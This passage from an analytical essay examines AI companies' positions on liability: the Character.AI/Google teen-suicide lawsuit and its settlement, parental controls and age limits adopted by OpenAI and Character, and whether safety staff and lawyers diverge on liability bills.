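The main case against Google over a teenager's death involved Character.AI, a chatbot service run by another company, Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the service. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

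Character's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had helped develop LaMDA, the chatbot that Google held back before ChatGPT appeared. They left Google in 2021, reportedly frustrated that it wouldn't release their work. Character had been less cautious than Google with its chatbots, but in August 2024, six months after Setzer's death, Google hired the founders back and licensed the company's technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

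Google argued that it was entirely separate from Character and had not created, designed or managed the service. Garcia replied that Google had contributed to the technology and had known about its dangers. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go forward, including some against Google. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design. Character had argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but she said she was not yet prepared to hold that it was.

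In January 2026 Character and Google agreed to settle this case and several similar ones. They didn't disclose the terms, and settling doesn't show that either company accepted blame. The settlement also meant that no appeals court would use the case to decide how far product liability covers chatbots.

Google's defense is consistent with Friend's statement in New York, because a company can agree that the law applies to AI and still deny that it made the AI in question. Any large investor in any industry would have said much the same, so the case provides almost no evidence about whether anyone at Google fears extinction.

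### Safeguards for ordinary users

While contesting these claims, the companies also protected users in ways that no framework required. All three had rules against encouraging self-harm before these lawsuits, and Anthropic allowed only adults to use Claude. The age limit was fairly easy for Anthropic to accept, since it earned most of its money from businesses.

OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raine lawsuit and introduced them at the end of September 2025. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager couldn't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if OpenAI detected signs of serious distress. OpenAI also began estimating users' ages so it could apply stricter settings to minors. Character went further in November 2025 by stopping people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, and it must have lost some of its most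 active users as a result.

No court had ordered these measures, but they came after public and regulatory pressure. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children that September, and grieving parents had testified in the Senate. OpenAI may already have been working on the controls when the Raines sued, but ChatGPT had been available for almost three years by then. The timing suggests that the prospect of liability made at least some difference, which is an argument for keeping liability in place.

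In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Ramakrishnan worries that companies will avoid collecting such figures because plaintiffs could use them, yet OpenAI published this one during the Raine case. The announcement was partly publicity, since it also advertised improvements in OpenAI's newest model. Still, the disclosure is harder to explain as self-protection, because a company that cared about present harm only as a legal problem would probably have kept the number private.

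### Safety staff and lawyers

These episodes would be easier to reconcile with the frameworks if different people were responsible for each. Safety researchers who fear catastrophe might write the frameworks, while lawyers and lobbyists who may never think about extinction answer legal claims and take positions on bills. In that case, nobody would need to be insincere.

OpenAI partly fits this description. Madry, a researcher, led the work on its framework, while Kwon, a former general counsel of the company, signed its letter on SB 1047. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) describes a letter in which two former OpenAI researchers who had worked on safety, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, criticised the company's opposition to the bill. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, many of them from companies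 that opposed the bill, signed an open letter asking Newsom to approve it. The signatories chose themselves, so the letter shows that the split existed but not how many people were on each side.

At Anthropic the division is much less clear. Amodei, who wrote much of the Responsible Scaling Policy, also signed the August letter. Of the two companies, Anthropic was also more favorable to liability for catastrophes. We would expect this if it matters whether the person who decides a company's legal position fears catastrophe. But with only two companies to compare, the difference could equally reflect Anthropic's smaller consumer business, which gave it fewer injured users to worry about.

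A New York City Council hearing offered another small test of whether safety researchers are more willing than their colleagues to accept liability. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff, while Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads its Frontier Red Team, a group that looks for dangerous capabilities in its models. If safety researchers were more willing, and free to say so, Graham should have given the clearest answer, but Google's policy director did. Graham may not have been free to say what he thought, since Anthropic's lawyers presumably prepared him for the hearing.

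The explanation works better for lawsuits than for bills. A chief executive can leave the details of a defense to lawyers, who have a professional duty to defend the client and may also have to satisfy an insurer. But a bill that limits liability for mass deaths concerns the same subject as the company's framework, and the senior executives who approve the framework would normally approve support for the bill too. If Altman approved OpenAI's support for SB 3444, the person who warned in 2015 that AI might end humanity was on both sides of the supposed division. If he didn't, he left a question about catastrophe to people who may not have shared his fear.

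Internal records could show which of these happened. The explanation would gain support if safety staff at OpenAI first heard about SB 3444 from journalists, or if they objected and were overruled. Drafts showing that outside lawyers or insurers chose the defenses in Raine would also support it. Messages in which safety leaders recommended immunity would count against it. Musk's lawsuit revealed Brockman's private notes, so another case might eventually produce similar records. OpenAI could settle part of the question sooner by disclosing who approved its support for SB 3444 and whether anyone on the Preparedness team read the bill first.
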